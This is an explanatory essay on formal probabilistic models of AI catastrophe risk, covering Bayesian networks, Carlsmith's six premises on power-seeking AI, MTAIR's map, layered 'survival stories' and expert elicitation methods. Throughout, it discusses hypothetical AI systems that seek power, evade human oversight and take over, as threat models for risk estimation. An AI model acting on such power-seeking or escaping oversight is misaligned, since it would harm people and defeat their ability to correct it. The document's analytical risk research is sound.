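# Representing Conflicting Expert Views in Formal Models of AI Risk, and Keeping the Models Current

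## What a formal model of AI risk contains

A formal model of AI risk is an explicit structure of variables and probabilities from which anyone can compute the probability of a harm from artificial intelligence. The harm may be as ordinary as a wave of AI-written phishing emails or as extreme as the permanent loss of human control over the future. Most writing about the extreme cases is prose, and a reader can finish a hundred pages on why advanced AI is dangerous without learning whether the author puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty or one in two, or which step of the argument is most uncertain. An author who writes the same argument as a model has to name each step and put a number on it. A critic can then change one number and see how much the overall probability changes.

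Safety engineers have worked this way since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take that study as an inspiration. But they stress that nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor fails, while nobody can yet do so for a general-purpose AI system. They still think building a model is worthwhile, even before anyone has filled in the numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

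### Bayesian networks

Modellers can choose from several types of formal model, but they don't agree on which type suits which risk. The Bayesian network is among the most flexible. It is a graph without loops, in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow marks a direct dependence. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. The variables and arrows make up the model's structure, and the numbers in the tables are its parameters.

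Suppose a company is about to release an AI system. Three things are uncertain: whether the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend (M); whether the company's monitoring of it is weak (W); and whether the system causes a serious incident in its first year (H, for harm). Arrows run from M to H and from W to H. A modeller puts the probability of M at 20% and of W at 50%, and fills in the table for H as follows.

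| The system | The monitoring | Probability of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| misaligned | weak | 50% |
| misaligned | strong | 20% |
| as intended | weak | 10% |
| as intended | strong | 1% |

That makes six numbers in all. A complete account of the three variables is their joint distribution, the probability of each of the eight possible combinations, and the network yields all eight because the joint distribution splits into factors, one for each node:

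P(M, W, H) = P(M) × P(W) × P(H | M, W)

The upright bar means "given". The probability that the system is misaligned, the monitoring weak and the incident real is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. The same rule holds for a network of any size:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The model needs fewer numbers because it has no arrow between M and W. Leaving out that arrow assumes that learning about the system's goals would tell us nothing about the company's monitoring. More generally, once the values of a node's parents are known, the node is independent of every other variable that isn't downstream of it. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives this condition and the factorisation as equivalent definitions of a Bayesian network. A missing arrow is a claim about the world, just as the numbers in the tables are, but it is easier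 to overlook. In this example the claim is also doubtful, because a careless company may well do badly on both the system's goals and monitoring. The modeller would then need an arrow between M and W, or a further node for carelessness with arrows into both.

Once the tables are complete, the modeller can use the six figures in them to calculate other probabilities, either forwards from causes to effects or backwards from effects to causes. The probability of an incident is 11.4%, the sum of the four combinations that include one. If evaluators then establish that the system is misaligned, this rises to 35%. Working backwards, if an incident happens, the probability that the system is misaligned rises from 20% to 61%, which is the share of that 11.4% in which M is true. If investigators then find that the monitoring was weak, the probability of misalignment falls to 56%, because weak monitoring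 partly explains the incident. If they find instead that the monitoring was strong, it rises from 61% to 83%.

In a Bayesian network, a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 rows, all of which someone has to fill in. Because the graph can't contain loops, it also has no direct way to represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network for AI-assisted cyberattacks as a way to set risk thresholds, with phishing as the case study, and both limits apply to it.

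### Carlsmith's six premises

A chain is the simplest kind of network, and the best-known argument about AI catastrophe has that shape. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asks how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He concentrates on what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understand well enough what they would gain by having power over people. Each of his premises is conditional on all the earlier ones.

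| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
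| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. Drawn as a network, the argument has six nodes, each with all the earlier ones as parents, and its complete probability tables would hold 63 numbers. He supplies only the six for the rows in which every earlier premise is true. Some of the blank rows describe real dangers. For example, a laboratory might build and release a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the premises between low and high guesses, and the total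 ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

### Disagreeing about a number, a structure or a meaning

The simplest way to reject the 5% estimate is to keep the premises and change their probabilities, which is a disagreement about parameters. Nate Soares does this in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. His quick estimates for the six premises are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

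Because the two sets of figures share one structure, the gap between them can be traced to particular premises. Replacing only Carlsmith's numbers for premises 3 and 5 with Soares's raises the total from 5% to about 27%. On premise 5, Carlsmith thinks that a disaster doing around a trillion dollars of damage might make the world take the danger seriously. Soares doubts that such a disaster will happen, because he sees only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do that much damage but not kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic.

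Some disputes over parameters have little to do with forecasting. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that one can deny premise 6 on ethical grounds, for example by holding that adding good lives that would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Someone with that view might give premise 6 a probability far below 95% while agreeing with Carlsmith about everything machines will do.

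Soares also objects to the model's structure, and changing the numbers would not answer this objection. He argues that people like to look reasonably unsure, so they give each step of a long argument close to even odds. The product then tends towards 1 in 64 (about 1.5%) with six steps and 1 in 8 with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had foreseen some of this and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The agreement is a weak check, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

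Soares would rather list the conditions for survival than the conditions for catastrophe. In his version, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers these figures as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith replies that survival does not strictly need all three conditions, since there is some chance of getting through with less time or with a mediocre research community. Leaving out that chance understates the probability of survival, just as Carlsmith's own chain gives only a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

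Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that a series of statements are all true, provided that each probability is conditional on all the earlier statements, which people find hard to do. Soares suspects that some underlying factor links the premises, so that if the first four hold, the fifth is more likely than it looked from the start. Carlsmith grants the point in his replies and suggests that a general incompetence of civilisation is one such factor.

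A Bayesian network can represent the suggestion as an extra node with arrows into premises 4 and 5. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, premise 4 has a probability of 40% and premise 5 has 20%; if they are incompetent, the probabilities are 90% and 60%. The averages are 65% and 40%, as in Carlsmith's table. But if premise 4 is true, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the probability of premise 5 rises to 48%, and the total rises from 5.1% to 6.1%. A shared cause of this strength matters, but the total stays far below 69%. Reaching 69% would require a much stronger link, or one that affects most of the premises.

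Thorstad's work suggests another possible shared cause. The leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that anyone has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, just as most people find money useful but don't rob banks to get it. If he is right, both premises weaken together, and a model with no node for instrumental convergence has no single place to record the change.

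Modelers can even choose different steps for the same argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith's argument but divides it into different claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's chain has no separate node for that claim.

Disagreement about meaning is harder to spot, because it can look like disagreement about probabilities. Two experts who agree about every AI system could still put 95% and 40% beside the same label if they define it differently. Thorstad collects definitions of "misaligned" and finds that some authors apply the word to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. Under a definition by goals, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and almost any system would qualify. Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended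 behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, and premise 3 narrows this further to seeking power on inputs that the system would actually receive.

The wording of the condition can cause similar errors. Thorstad restates the six premises as free-standing claims, which suits his purpose, but a reader who assigned probabilities to those claims and multiplied them would be treating the premises as independent.

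Soares, for example, acknowledges that he never fully adopts Carlsmith's definition of APS systems and instead reasons with a broader notion, roughly AI that can think long and deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies. He says this substitution may explain some of the apparent disagreement and may also shift part of it from one premise to another. Carlsmith had warned in a footnote that people who dispute a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". Modelers therefore need to check that two experts interpret a node the same way before averaging their figures for it.

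Any model of this kind has two problems. The first is that a model built by one team expresses one worldview, a connected set of beliefs about which variables will matter as AI develops, how they are linked and how likely they are. Carlsmith chose the premises as well as the figures, and he notes that the people with whom he discusses AI most are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Others can replace his numbers, but his model cannot represent the views of people who would have chosen different variables or links, and worried and sceptical forecasters disagree very widely. The second problem is that a model describes the time at which it was built. Carlsmith wrote in April 2021, when GPT-3 was his example of a language model, and although he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, the six figures in the report still multiply to 5%. Jackson and colleagues,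 in their workshop paper, find that most current risk models are similarly static and set one likely line of attack against one assumed defence, although both attack and defence change from month to month. Modellers can build time into the structure, which requires many more parameters, or revise and replace their models often. The experts at the workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

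## How a hand-built model comes to express one view

Carlsmith's six premises express one person's view, and he never claimed otherwise. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) is more instructive because its members set out to map the disagreements of a whole field, but the calculation they published still used one author's structure.

### From a diagram of disputes to a calculation

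MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah was then a doctoral student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). The diagram's boxes contain disputed questions, such as whether the first artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at almost all economically relevant mental work, will behave like a single agent with goals. Arrows connect the answers to further questions and to the research approaches they favour. Cottier and Shah meant the arrows to show loose relations of evidence and attached no probabilities to them.

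They also left out premises they considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This kept the diagram readable, but left no box where a sceptic could record an objection to one of those premises.

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project that built on this diagram, with initial funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The first of two planned stages was a qualitative map linking disputed hypotheses to safety research agendas and catastrophe scenarios. Team members divided up the subject, reviewed the literature on each part, drew the boxes and arrows, and asked outside researchers for comments. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A would change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. One path starts from the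 dispute over whether advanced AI will act as an agent. The answer affects whether a system would try to modify itself, which affects how fast AI abilities could grow, and so the probability of catastrophe.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, presents the map in six parts. "High-level machine intelligence" roughly means machines about as capable as people at most kinds of work.

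| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and priors | What cases such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could lead to it |
| Growth in abilities | Whether progress is gradual or sudden, and whether systems improve themselves |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces systems that pursue objectives of their own |
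| Safety research | Whether and how each research agenda could make systems safer |
| Failure modes | Takeover by AI systems, and gradual loss of control |

In the second stage, the team planned to collect probabilities from experts and attach them to the map. The software would then repeatedly draw random values for the uncertain inputs and record how often each catastrophe followed. Users could run it on the probabilities of a chosen group of experts, on a weighted average of all the experts' probabilities, or on their own.

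The team finished the map but not this second stage. The report describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take in probabilities, but experts had not yet filled in the model. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the project's online series, explains part of the delay. The team had tested its methods for questioning experts only internally, and it first wanted to check whether experts understood the terms in the same way. Experts' estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive are of little use if they define it differently.

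The team chose a program called Analytica over a large Bayesian network, mainly because of the work needed to fill in the network's probability tables. Analytica lets a modeller link quantities with formulas instead, and store separate values for different viewpoints. But the team gave up much of the ability to reason backward from effects to causes, which makes Bayesian networks useful when new evidence arrives.

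### Weighing an argument against base rates

Members of the project published a working calculation in 2023, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They built a new Analytica model of about 150 objects around Carlsmith's premises, rather than adding numbers to the map. They used estimates that Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and added an option to fit a distribution to the spread of those estimates.

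Carlsmith's argument is an inside view, meaning it breaks the question into steps or causes. An outside view is based on how comparable cases turned out. The article discusses five sets of such cases, or reference classes. One treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species, with humans' displacement of other animals as the precedent. Another is the track record of detailed predictions of human extinction. The remaining three are claims that the present is the most important period in history, the record of futurists in general, and the record of forecasts about transformative technologies.

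People can draw opposite conclusions from the same reference class, so reference classes don't settle much by themselves. Someone who reasons as if placed at random in human history will think this century is very unlikely to be the decisive one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues instead that the present is already unusual, because economic growth is close to its historical peak and can't continue for more than a few thousand years.

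Users of the model weigh such considerations themselves and enter a credence between 0, for no risk, and 1, for certain catastrophe. Some of the outside-view boxes contain no formula, and the dashed arrows leading from them only remind the user what to consider. The user then sets the weight of the inside view, with the outside view fixed at 1. If the inside-view premises multiply to 10% and the outside-view credence is 2%, the weighted average is 8% when the inside view has a weight of 3, and 6% when the weights are equal. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give the outside view more influence than the default settings did.

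Some outside-view evidence, such as the poor record of extinction predictions, concerns whether arguments like Carlsmith's are reliable at all. It is a reason to discount the 10%, and the size of the discount depends on what the user would believe about AI if the argument were worthless. Averaging the two figures instead treats them as rival answers to one question. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls its outside-view approaches "simplistic" and describes a deep merger of inside and outside views as close to impossible.

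### Which variables, and which ending

A model can't help assess an argument if it lacks the variables the argument is about. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) illustrates this with a dispute over whether a rocket will reach the Moon. A critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Assessing that objection requires a model that represents the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the length of the flight. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose, even if it is accurate in every other respect.

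Disagreements about cause and effect seem to be common in this field. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the two sides' points of disagreement in debates about existential risk from AI. About 37% concern causal models, 25% forecasts, 19% facts, 16% values and 3% definitions. If those proportions are roughly right, a model that lets critics change the numbers but not the causal arrows can't represent a large part of the dispute.

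The workshop participants had trouble with Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage on the way to taking over. Some were thinking of a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, or of a system that gains power legally because people keep delegating to it. Neither scenario fits well with a trillion-dollar disaster as an intermediate step. A few of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown into premises at all, and the model has no figures from them. Any median across the reviewers therefore leaves out the people who objected most to the structure.

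The choice of final outcome matters just as much. Engineers who draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, must first choose the failure to analyse, which Jackson and colleagues call the "top event". In a nuclear plant this might be damage to the core. For AI it could be any of several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between biological survival, the capacity to keep a civilisation running, and meaningful human agency, and treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints. Suppose an expert puts the chance of humanity permanently losing control at 10% and thinks that everyone would die in a fifth of those cases. A model that ends in extinction will give 2%, and a model that ends in loss of control will give 10%, although the expert's beliefs are the same.

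MTAIR's map has two main outcomes, a takeover by misaligned machines and a gradual loss of control. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen has no obvious way to represent that view in the map.

### Steps, routes and layers

Suppose a modeller multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to an AI takeover and gets 5%, then adds two more routes to catastrophe: an engineered pandemic, at 4%, and a slow loss of control, at 3%. If the three are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97, or 11.5%, close to the plain sum of 12%. Adding a route can never lower the total, while adding a step to a chain can never raise it, so the estimates of a modeller who keeps thinking of dangers and one who keeps thinking of obstacles will drift apart, even if the two would agree about every item on both lists.

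The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to survive. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way for one of these premises to be false, and there are four:

- Technical plateau (T): scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau (C): humanity bans the research that would make it so.
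- Alignment (A): extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight (O): people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

They treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese in which the holes are failures. Any one layer is enough to save humanity, so disaster happens only if all four fail:

P(disaster) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

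The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but each factor is now the probability that a layer of protection fails. If each step to disaster were simply the failure of one layer, the two methods would have to give the same total. In practice the totals can differ, because modellers never list everything. A chain of steps counts a future as safe if it misses any listed step, while a layered model counts a future as a disaster if every listed layer fails.

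Consider a forecaster who divides 1,000 equally likely futures like this:

| What happens | Futures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers hold AI back | 200 | survival |
| Humanity bans the research | 80 | survival |
| Extremely powerful AI has safe goals | 360 | survival |
| It has destructive goals, but people detect and disable it | 180 | survival |
| Oversight fails, but rival AI systems keep each other in check | 80 | survival |
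| Oversight fails, and one system seizes power | 60 | disaster |
| Oversight fails, and people lose control gradually, with no seizure of power | 40 | disaster |

This forecaster puts the probability of disaster at 10%. A modeller who uses the four layers will ask how often each fails once the earlier ones have failed. The answers are 80%, 90%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 18%. A modeller who thinks in steps may ask for the probability that extremely powerful AI exists (72%), that its goals are then destructive (50%), that oversight then fails (50%) and that one system then seizes power (a third). These multiply to 6%.

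Both modellers have recorded the forecaster's beliefs and multiplied correctly, but each model leaves out some futures. The first needs a fifth layer for the 80 futures in which rival systems keep each other in check, and the second needs another route for the 40 in which people gradually lose control. With these additions, both models give 10%.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Cappelen and his co-authors about the missing layer, Dung argues that the survival-stories approach may overestimate the risk because the stories may not cover every future without a disaster. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, which might keep gaining power without limit. Neither plateau story would then seem to apply. Carlsmith's chain is biased toward underestimating the risk, because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

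A modeller has to decide which way to err, and that decision usually reflects a view about AI. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes reversing the usual starting point, so that a decision-maker assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. That assumption is natural for someone like Soares, who expects alignment to be extremely difficult and countermeasures to fail. Other researchers think humanity could survive without a plan, as it has with earlier threats. They suspect that forecasters often underestimate how strongly people react once a danger becomes visible.

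Framing also affects whether uncertainty about the probabilities themselves raises or lowers the median estimate of risk. Suppose disaster takes two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The probability of disaster is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same result the modeller would get by entering 50% for each step. If survival instead needs two conditions to hold together, as in Soares's framing, and each has the same uncertain probability, the mean probability of disaster is 75% and the median rises to 91%.

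The same thing happens in the Analytica model. As the team made Carlsmith's six inputs more uncertain, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that the probability of catastrophe is the mean, so the lower median does not mean lower risk. Anyone who quotes the median from a model of this kind should say whether the modeller asked what catastrophe requires or what avoiding it requires.

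### Yes-or-no answers and assumed independence

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines the assumptions behind the four layers. Someone who knows nothing about the layers might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the probability of disaster 6.25%. But the best way to oversee very powerful AI may well be to use other AI, which won't work if nobody can align AI. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives the two equal shares. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so the chance that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25% and the probability of disaster rises to 9.375%. This is a 50% increase, although Grossi puts it at roughly 33%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so fails if the ban has failed, raises the probability of disaster to 10.4%.

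These figures depend on splitting probabilities equally between the possibilities one happens to list, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. The last factor in the formula is also defined as the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so an expert who takes that condition seriously will have allowed for the problem before giving a number. The correction matters for people who make the easy mistake of considering each layer separately and writing down 50% each time. The Analytica model has a related weakness. It treats uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's six inputs as independent of the others, which the team thinks is probably wrong.

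Each layer can also only hold or fail, so the model can't distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. Grossi argues that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima cut research funding so sharply that countries still run older and less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI might likewise leave researchers worse prepared to oversee the systems that someone builds anyway. Suppose oversight fails 50% of the time if nobody has tried a ban, and 70% of the time after a failed attempt. A yes-or-no model counts both cases as "no ban" and gives them a single probability that oversight fails. If the two cases are equally likely, that probability is 60%, and a government deciding whether to attempt a ban can't see from it that a failed attempt would make oversight more likely to fail.

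Carlsmith's third premise, that alignment is much harder than building attractive but power-seeking systems, has the same problem. The workshop participants noticed that it can be true in a world where careful companies have aligned systems and reckless competitors don't. The careful companies' systems might help with defence. Anyone estimating the next premise has to average over that world, a world with no aligned systems, and several others. The team suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale of difficulty and letting the probability of success vary along it.

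Grossi tries to cover everything unlisted with a final layer called "other". At even odds, the extra layer halves the disaster probability from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate survival stories, each with even odds of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so the result depends largely on the modeller's temperament.

### One perspective per model?

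Meyer (2025) criticises MTAIR on several grounds in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter that proposes automating such work with language models. Building a model took too much labour, between 200 and 400 expert-hours by Meyer's estimate. The models had to be almost completely rebuilt whenever the evidence changed, and they were hard to use without the software. Each model also represented only one worldview at a time, so comparing worldviews meant building separate models.

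The labour figure is an estimate based on the team's reports and the complexity of the models, not on recorded hours. It amounts to five to ten weeks of full-time work for one person, which is plausible for formalising a single long argument but looks low for the whole map. MTAIR credits sixteen people, who would have reached 400 hours after working only 25 hours each.

Meyer also describes MTAIR as translating arguments into Bayesian networks and gathering estimates through structured expert interviews. The first description conflicts with the team's own account of why it avoided such networks, and the second seems inconsistent with the fact that the project had not yet tried its elicitation methods on outsiders. The chapter's summary of Carlsmith also shows how easily someone translating another person's argument by hand can alter it. The summary replaces his first premise, at 65% by 2070,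 with transformative AI "this century" at 80%, and its six figures multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% it reports.

The criticism that a model expresses a single perspective is unfair to the map but fits the 2023 calculation much better. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* lists disagreements among the things the team set out to chart, and the map has room for both sides of disputes such as whether AI abilities will grow suddenly or slowly. The 2023 model can hold many reviewers' numbers, but they all apply to Carlsmith's premises, and the team acknowledges that it has no second detailed model to compare with them. The map could represent several views partly because nobody had to compute anything from it.

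Defenders of explicit models can reply that people who make decisions about AI already rely on probabilities, whether or not they write them down. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* makes this point. When someone writes out a single view as a model, others can at least criticize it. Every objection in this section was possible because Carlsmith, MTAIR, or Cappelen and his co-authors stated their assumptions clearly enough.

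There is some evidence from elsewhere that this can help people agree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies disagreed for decades over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a shared model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations backed the same plan, and California made it law. But experts on AI risk are arguing about systems that don't exist yet, so they can't inspect them as those organisations could inspect the platforms, and a critic can correct a missing variable only after noticing that it is missing. When the MTAIR team published its map, it asked readers to point out uncertainties it had missed.

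## Eliciting structures and probabilities from experts

A team that wants its model to represent more than the team's own worldview has to get the variables, arrows and probabilities from other people. Elicitation is a structured way to do this. The organisers choose the experts, agree with them on what each variable means, draw the graph, ask for the probabilities, show everyone the answers and ask again.

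### Choosing experts and agreeing on terms

Few people know a lot about both AI and the kind of harm a risk model covers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from such experts. They have tested their method on AI-assisted cybercrime. For the companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Nine volunteers can give estimates and explain them, but their answers can't show how common a view is among cybersecurity experts.

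The choice of panel matters even more for a subject like AI takeover, where whole schools of thought disagree. Five people who think like Soares would fill in very different tables from five who think like Thorstad. Inviting only one of these groups would therefore decide much of the result in advance.

The experts then need to agree on terms. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, warns that experts working remotely can diverge widely because some misinterpret the variables, the evidence or the task. In the example of the company releasing an AI system, the network has a node for a serious incident in the first year. Before anyone estimates that probability, the organisers have to say how much damage makes an incident serious, and whether it counts if a customer had removed the safeguards.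 Murray and colleagues similarly define "can solve a task" in their questions to mean that an AI system succeeds on that task more than nine times out of ten, also handles easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones.

### Drawing the graph

Most software for Bayesian networks assumes that users already know how to turn an argument into a graph. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system for groups who don't, called Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded its development.

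Delphi is a method for getting judgments from a group without letting the loudest or most senior member dominate. Participants are anonymous, and each first answers alone. A facilitator collects the answers, often with reasons, and sends everyone a summary. Participants then answer again and may change what they said. The rounds can continue until the answers settle, but most changes come in the second round and few studies go beyond the third. The facilitator then combines the final answers, usually with equal weights.

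BARD applies this to a whole network. A group lists the competing hypotheses and the main evidence, chooses the variables, draws the arrows, fills in the tables, tries out the network on particular scenarios and writes a report. At each step, participants must post their own attempt before seeing anyone else's, and the system encourages them to give a reason for each choice. The developers recommend starting with the outcome of interest and its closest causes, then adding a few variables at a time. A facilitator assembles the group's version from the participants' work.

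Full Delphi rounds at every step would have taken too long, so the developers relaxed the method. Once participants have posted an attempt, they can read the others' work immediately and move on at their own pace. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that this may reintroduce some of the biases Delphi is meant to prevent, and they had not compared the two versions directly.

IARPA's own trial of BARD ended early because too many volunteers dropped out. The developers therefore ran a trial with paid participants, which Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Individuals vs. BARD*. They randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams of six to nine members or to a group of 58 who worked alone with ordinary office software and pen and paper. Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems about weighing evidence, and outside raters marked their reports. The teams'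 average score was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations above the individuals' average, depending on the problem. If the individuals' scores follow a bell curve, even the smallest difference puts the average team above about 92% of individuals.

Two earlier experiments help separate the effect of the network from that of the group. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* reports a test comparing people who used BARD on their own with people who had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. The BARD users did better by 0.8 standard deviations, in groups of 29 and 30 participants. In the other experiment, even a little Delphi-style contact improved the graphs people drew by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

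The large trial compared teams with individuals, so part of the difference may come from having more people on the problem. The developers say they lacked the resources for a control condition with teams. Many participants also dropped out. Nicholson and colleagues report that 145 of 198 team members took part in all five weeks, but only 23 of the 44 individuals who started remained at the end.

For AI risk, a more important limitation is that the test problems stated all the relevant probabilities, so each problem had a correct answer. The trial therefore shows that groups of beginners can turn agreed facts into a sound analysis, but not what happens when experts disagree about the facts. In that case BARD's facilitator makes the final decision, and may merge several graphs or adopt one participant's graph. If half of a panel thinks that public alarm after an AI disaster would lead to effective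 regulation and half thinks it would not, the final network will contain whichever answer the facilitator chose.

### Filling in the tables

Once the graph exists, experts have to supply its probabilities. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. With four parents, each expert has to give 16 probabilities, so five experts give 80. A fifth parent doubles the total to 160.

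Modellers usually reduce the work by asking for a few rows and calculating the rest. The noisy-OR rule does this by treating the parents as separate causes, each of which may or may not produce the effect. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first cause would produce the effect by itself, and the product includes only the causes that are present. The leak is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. With four causes, an expert gives five numbers instead of sixteen.

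Another shortcut is interpolation, where the expert gives probabilities for the best and worst cases, and perhaps a weight for each parent, and a formula fills in the probabilities in between. Both shortcuts can go badly wrong, as the example of the company and its AI system shows. The modeller filled in the four rows of that example's table directly.

| The system | The monitoring | Direct answer | Noisy-OR | Interpolation with equal weights |
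|---|---|---|---|---|
| misaligned | weak | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| misaligned | strong | 20% | 20% | 25.5% |
| as intended | weak | 10% | 10% | 25.5% |
| as intended | strong | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Overall probability of an incident | | 11.4% | 9.1% | 18.2% |

The leak in the noisy-OR column is 1%. Removing it from the 20% and 10% rows leaves about 19% for misalignment and 9% for weak monitoring, and combining all three gives 27% for the top row. But the modeller had put that row at 50%, because weak monitoring gives a misaligned system more opportunity to do harm. Noisy-OR cannot represent causes that make each other worse, and many arguments about AI risk depend on this kind of interaction.

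Interpolation assumes that each parent moves the probability by a fixed amount, whatever states the other parents are in. With end points of 1% and 50%, the two middle rows must add up to 51%, however the expert divides the weight between the parents. The modeller's own figures for those rows add up to 30%, so no choice of weights can reproduce them. A quick check is to ask the expert directly about a row that the formula has filled in.

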